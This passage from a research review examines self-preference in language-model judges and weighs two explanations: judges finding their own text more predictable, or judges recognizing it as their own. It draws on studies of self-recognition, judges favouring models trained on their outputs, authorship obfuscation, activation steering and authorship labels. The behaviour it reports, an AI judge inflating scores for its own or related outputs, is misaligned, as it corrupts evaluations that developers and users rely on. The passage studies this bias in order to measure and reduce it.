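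The evidence against familiarity as an explanation is weaker than it may seem. A judge's own outputs were so predictable that they rarely fell outside the lowest quarter by perplexity, which made the ratios for the other three quarters too erratic to use. Even within the lowest quarter, the judge's own outputs could have been the most predictable. Each judge wrote about a twelfth of all outputs, so its work could fit entirely in the bottom third of that quarter. The ratio of 1.48 could therefore still partly reflect perplexity. A convincing test would match individual outputs on perplexity, or at least use much narrower groups.

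The other two benchmarks give less support to either explanation. On IFEval, the ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter was not clearly different from 1, which fits familiarity, but recognized and unrecognized outputs also had similar ratios, with overlapping intervals. On HealthBench, the judges were no more lenient toward outputs they recognized than toward those of unrelated models. The gap between recognized and unrecognized outputs came from the judges being stricter toward the unrecognized ones.

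That strictness is also a problem for the simple reading of the LiveCodeBench result, that recognition causes self-preference. If it did, judges that failed to recognize their own code should treat it like anyone else's, and the ratio should be about 1. A ratio of 0.72 means that they were harder on it. Apparently the recognized and unrecognized outputs differed in some other way that affected the verdicts.

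The recognition split may partly reflect length, if judges more readily claim long programs as their own. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest. A judge might also claim a program because it looks correct, in which case the favorable verdict would explain the recognition. The split's figures also combine nine judges, so a lenient judge that claims most outputs as its own would contribute mainly to the recognized group. Because recognition was not randomly assigned, the split can't separate these possibilities from an effect of recognition.

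### Relatives and students

If familiarity explains self-preference, judges should also favor text by similar models. *Who Judges Matters*, a September 2026 study of judge panels, allows a test of this without interference from self-preference, because no judge saw its own answers. The judges and writers came from four series of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The study compares the support that the same answers received from a related judge and from unrelated ones, so answer quality alone cannot produce the difference. Related judges gave the answers 55.1% support on average, and unrelated judges gave them 48.3%.

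The answers were also much more predictable to related judges. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for a related judge and −1.38 for an unrelated one, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4, as in the example above. When the researchers added this difference in likelihood to a statistical model that already accounted for quality, style and length, their estimate of family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log odds. This means that being related to the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it. The remaining preference was statistically significant. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning, by contrast, did not predict the verdicts.

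The study warns against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Something else, such as a shared idea of how to organize advice, could make an answer both predictable and attractive to related judges. Coefficients in this type of statistical model can also change for technical reasons when researchers add a variable. The likelihood measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. *Who Judges Matters* proposes a better test, in which researchers change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed.

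Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the familiarity explanation. A judge in this study could not correctly recognize an answer as its own, though it might have mistaken a related model's answer for its own. Much of the preference for answers from the same model family still correlated with predictability.

A model can also favor another developer's model that was trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each model's answers. The three large models then judged these students against each other. When students of GPT-4o and Gemini were compared, each judge gave its own student a win rate that was, on average, 24% (Mistral) or 28% (Qwen) above the mean of the two judges' rates for that student.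 For students of Llama and Gemini, the figures were 16% and 22%. There was almost no effect between students of GPT-4o and Llama.

The judges could not reliably identify their students. They picked out a student's answer from a pair correctly between 30% and 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their source. The bias between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when the formatting was removed.

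These results show that a judge can favor text that resembles its own without being able to identify its source. They fit the familiarity hypothesis, but Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity. The judges may instead have favored particular features, such as tone or layout, that their students had learned from them. That would differ from favoring predictable text, even if a judge's own text has those features and is also predictable to it.

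### Predictability as a cue for recognition

Self-recognition and low perplexity could both explain the preference. A model needs some cue to recognize its own text, and low perplexity would be a good one. If models use that cue, predictability would be part of how recognition works, and recognition would still lead to the preference. Panickssery and colleagues made a similar argument about wordiness.

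If self-preference disappears when a judge's own text and the alternatives are equally predictable, predictability might have influenced the verdict directly or been the cue that let the judge recognize its own text. The result can't distinguish these explanations, because matching perplexity would remove the preference in both cases. But if self-preference survives a precise match on perplexity, familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Familiarity also can't explain a change in verdict when only the authorship label changes, as in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, because the item being judged is identical.

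Whether models use perplexity as a cue seems to depend on what counts as recognition. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) asked a small Llama 3 model which texts it had written. (Nina Panickssery is a different person from the first author of the 2024 paper on self-preference.) In all four datasets, the model's own texts had much lower perplexity for it than human texts, so it could have used perplexity as a cue. But its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity, at most 0.16, and often in the wrong direction. It would usually have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

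G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less explicit form of recognition in which predictability does play a part. They had five chat models read answers written by each of the five and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. Part of the effect came from an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was, and changing that signal changed the model's certainty. The models could also report when someone else had written the start of their response, but G. and Lindsey found that these reports relied on a different mechanism.

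They did not ask the models to judge quality, so it is unknown whether the surprise signal affects their judgments. If it does, a judge could respond to its own text as familiar but still answer incorrectly when asked who wrote it. The recognition tests used by Panickssery and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all rely on that question, so they would miss this kind of recognition.

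## Whether models recognize their own text, and what changes when recognition does

Recognition can explain self-preference only if judges can recognize their own text, and researchers disagree about whether they can. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 identified its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Two later studies tested more models and other kinds of text, and found little evidence that models can recognize their own writing.

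### Recognizing the author or choosing the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, to write "security questions" whose answers would help a model tell its own reply from another model's. All ten models answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick the one it had written. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer.

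No model consistently recognized its own answers. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-3.5 could tell the answers apart but tended to choose the wrong one. In general, both weaker and stronger models identified the stronger model's answer as their own. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that models pick the answer they consider best, regardless of which model wrote it.

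The same habit could explain part of the 2024 result, since GPT-4 wrote the best summaries and was also the best at identifying its own. If so, recognition and preference scores were correlated because both measured preference.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model saw one text and a list of the ten models, and had to name the author. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only four models ever named themselves as the author of a 500-word text. On these texts, 97.7% of the guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

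To do well on this task, a model has to recognize its own name as well as its own writing. GPT-5, for example, rejected its own name in one case because it reasoned that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. In an easier task, models only had to say whether they had written the text. Average accuracy was 82% on 100-word texts and 72% on 500-word texts, both below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no. This comparison can understate recognition, because a model that claimed 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's would score only 76% despite being twice as likely to claim its own. Still, no model claimed many of its own texts without also claiming many by others.

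St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in test format and in the models compared. They tested 21 models and found that recognition was generally better when a model was shown two texts than when it was shown one. With only one text, the model has nothing to compare it with and must rely on knowledge of its own writing. They also confirmed that models tend to claim the text they consider better. Models were often near-perfect at identifying their own text when the other text came from a much weaker writer, but worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

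Quality does not fully explain the results, however. The researchers estimated how accurately each model would recognize its own text against a writer with the same Chatbot Arena rating. With two texts to compare, the average was 60%, and 17 of 23 model configurations were clearly above chance. Qwen 3 80B reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. With only one text to judge, the average was 54%. Models with equal overall ratings can still differ in quality on a particular task, so these figures may partly reflect a preference for the better text. They suggest that some models have a real but modest ability to recognize their own text, and that this ability depends heavily on the test.

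### Inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, may also carry information about authorship that doesn't show in its answers. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three small models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Qwen3-8B was right only 39% of the time on average. When the researchers sorted the texts using the model's activations and changed its answers to match, accuracy rose to 83%. The activations therefore contain clues to the author, but a separate classifier can find such clues in the text itself. The result doesn't show that the model uses them when it judges quality.

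Ackerman and Panickssery (Nina, not Arjun) looked for activations that affect a model's claims of authorship. The chat version of Llama 3 8B could distinguish its own text from human text, even after the researchers trimmed both to the same length, but trimming removed most of its ability to distinguish its text from other models'. When shown a single text, it did better than chance on three of four datasets, with accuracies of 57% to 66%. The base version, which had no chat training, performed at chance.

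The researchers took 290 pairs of texts, one written by the chat model and one by a person, in which the model had identified both correctly. They subtracted the model's average activations on the human texts from those on its own, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding this direction while the model answered made it claim nearly any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly any text. Removing the direction altogether cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to less than 30%, regardless of who had written the text. Adding the direction only to the activations for one of two texts, not to those for the answer, could also change which text the model claimed.

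The direction therefore helps determine what this model says about authorship, but it may represent something broader than "I wrote this". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical, so it may partly track how much a text resembles the output that chat training rewards. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test which texts the model preferred. Removing the direction from a judge and then measuring the judge's self-preference would test the recognition hypothesis more directly.

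*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might also recognize its own text by checking it against internal traces of what it had intended to write. This could work within a conversation, but a model judging its text in a new conversation has no such traces.

### Disguising the author

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in 2024 that researchers disguise a judge's text and see whether the judge still prefers it. Taslim Mahbub and Feng later ran a version of this test in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. Five models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

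In the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63. The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Both recognition and harmful self-preference fell, with a larger drop in recognition for the stronger models. Four additional judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Chose own wrong answer | After word swap | Recognized own answer | After word swap |
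|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The drops are small, but the swaps change little of the text. Lower quality probably doesn't explain the drops, since thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the swap and found no difference in quality. The swaps also affected a judge's verdicts much less when the altered answer came from another model.

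This experiment comes closer to testing the claim about individual texts that the 2024 paper left open. The 2024 fine-tuning changed the judge, whereas here the judge and the question stay the same and only the wording of one answer changes. But Mahbub and Feng report average changes, which don't show that a judge stopped preferring the same answers it stopped recognizing. The table gives some reason to doubt that it did, since Mistral Small had the largest drop in self-preference even though it hardly ever recognized its own answers before the change.

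The test also can't separate recognition from familiarity. Mahbub and Feng chose word swaps partly because of a technique for detecting machine-written text, which relies on small edits changing a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. A swap can therefore make an answer both less recognizable and less predictable to its author. The comparison with other models' answers doesn't solve this, because a judge would be more sensitive to changes in its own text under either explanation. To separate them, researchers would have to reduce recognition while keeping perplexity constant, or the reverse.

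In a test on code, preference changed but recognition did not. Another model rewrote Llama 3.3 70B's faulty programs in a different style without changing what they did. When Llama compared these with correct programs by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. The test used few programs, but a drop in recognition can't explain the improvement.

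Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, and so did recognition. The two answers still gave different options, and without a difference in style, the judge apparently picked the option it agreed with. This resembles the forum objection that a judge in effect answers the question again. It also suggests that the judge used agreement to decide which answer it had written, as the models in the security-question test seemed to use quality.

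The paraphrases should have made the competitor's answer more predictable to the judge, so a simple version of the familiarity hypothesis would also have predicted less self-preference. But Mahbub and Feng did not measure perplexity, and agreement could have outweighed the effect of perplexity. They also did not use the control for judge errors from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, so the percentages in the table include mistakes a judge would have made regardless of who wrote the answer.

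### Training recognition and steering preference

St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognize their own text better, then had each model rank its own answers among those of other models on AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions, although it chose them more often in a simpler two-answer test.

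After the researchers trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A general improvement in noticing style can't easily explain this, but GPT-OSS may have carried over a habit from training, as with the 2024 fine-tuning. The ranking task differs from the training task, which makes a carried-over habit less likely, but the effect was largest when the training most resembled the judging.

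Researchers have also changed self-preference without first changing recognition. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models supplied the gold labels. To discourage self-preference, the researchers added directions called "steering vectors" to the judge's activations. They made one vector by averaging the difference between activations on biased and unbiased verdicts, and the other by using optimization to find a direction that changed the verdict. The table shows how often each method reversed a verdict, using vectors made from prompts that hid authorship.

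| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on gold labels | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering by average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A perfect correction would reverse everything in the first column and nothing in the other two. Steering by average difference mostly pushed the judge toward the other model's summary, whether or not that summary was better. Steering by optimization also reversed about half of the correct verdicts. Fine-tuning fixed fewer errors but reversed far fewer correct verdicts.

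Even the 97% figure is a doubtful measure of the bias removed. When the researchers checked the gold labels against human judgments, people agreed with the labels in only 43.8% of the cases counted as unjustified self-preference. In most of those cases, people sided with Llama. Barzdukas and colleagues show that steering activations can control which summary a judge chooses, but they did not measure whether steering changed recognition, so their result doesn't show what causes the preference.

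### Telling the judge who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style as a factor by having models select sentences they had not written. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were given the same 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and settings. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for one story, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from one to seven on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

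In the first experiment, the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. After accounting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, a statistical model estimated that judges added 0.181 points to their own selections. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. If other judges score such a judge's selections low, and it gives them the same score as everything else, the statistical model counts the difference as self-preference even though the judge isn't favoring itself. Without those two judges, the estimate fell to 0.003.

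Leaving out judges after collecting the data can produce a preferred result, so the researchers also analyzed all ten judges, letting the bias differ from judge to judge. The estimate was again 0.181, but its 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The researchers therefore found no reliable average self-preference, though individual judges may have favored or penalized their own selections.

The researchers take this as evidence against the familiarity hypothesis, because a judge's own choices should be familiar to it. This argument is weak because they did not measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of someone else's sentences may be no more predictable to the model that chose them. They also did not test whether the judges could recognize their selections. If the judges found their selections neither more predictable nor recognizable, both hypotheses would predict no self-preference.

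The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with others it had rated almost equally in the first experiment. They then described each selection to the judge either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The average ratings were:

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
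| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, six rated selections higher when they were labeled as their own and lower when they were labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its ratings for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its ratings for the other label.

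Besides identifying the author, the label described the elements as ones the judge had earlier chosen as most useful for a story, so a high rating could partly reflect consistency with that choice. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

Real model names have a different effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged 30 blog posts they had written. Gemini chose its own post as the best 45% of the time without labels and 11% of the time with correct labels. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. The study is small, but Gemini's results suggest that a model's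 reputation can outweigh any preference for its own name. The 2024 label-swap test also used names, so it may also have mixed the effect of reputation with that of self-preference. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%.

In all these label experiments, researchers tell the judge who the author is. The recognition hypothesis is that a judge asked only which text is better detects, without being told, that one of them is its own, and that this changes its verdict. The label experiments provide evidence only about the second step.

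Recognition tests don't fully close this gap, because a judge that correctly identifies authorship when asked might not consider it while grading. Pombal and colleagues' comparison of recognized and unrecognized outputs used verdicts without labels, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Word swaps alter the text without mentioning authorship to the judge, but they also change how predictable the text is.

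The label effect matters in practice even if judges never infer authorship. In self-refinement, for example, the prompt may label a draft as the model's own, and hiding the author's name from judges in other settings would not remove that label.
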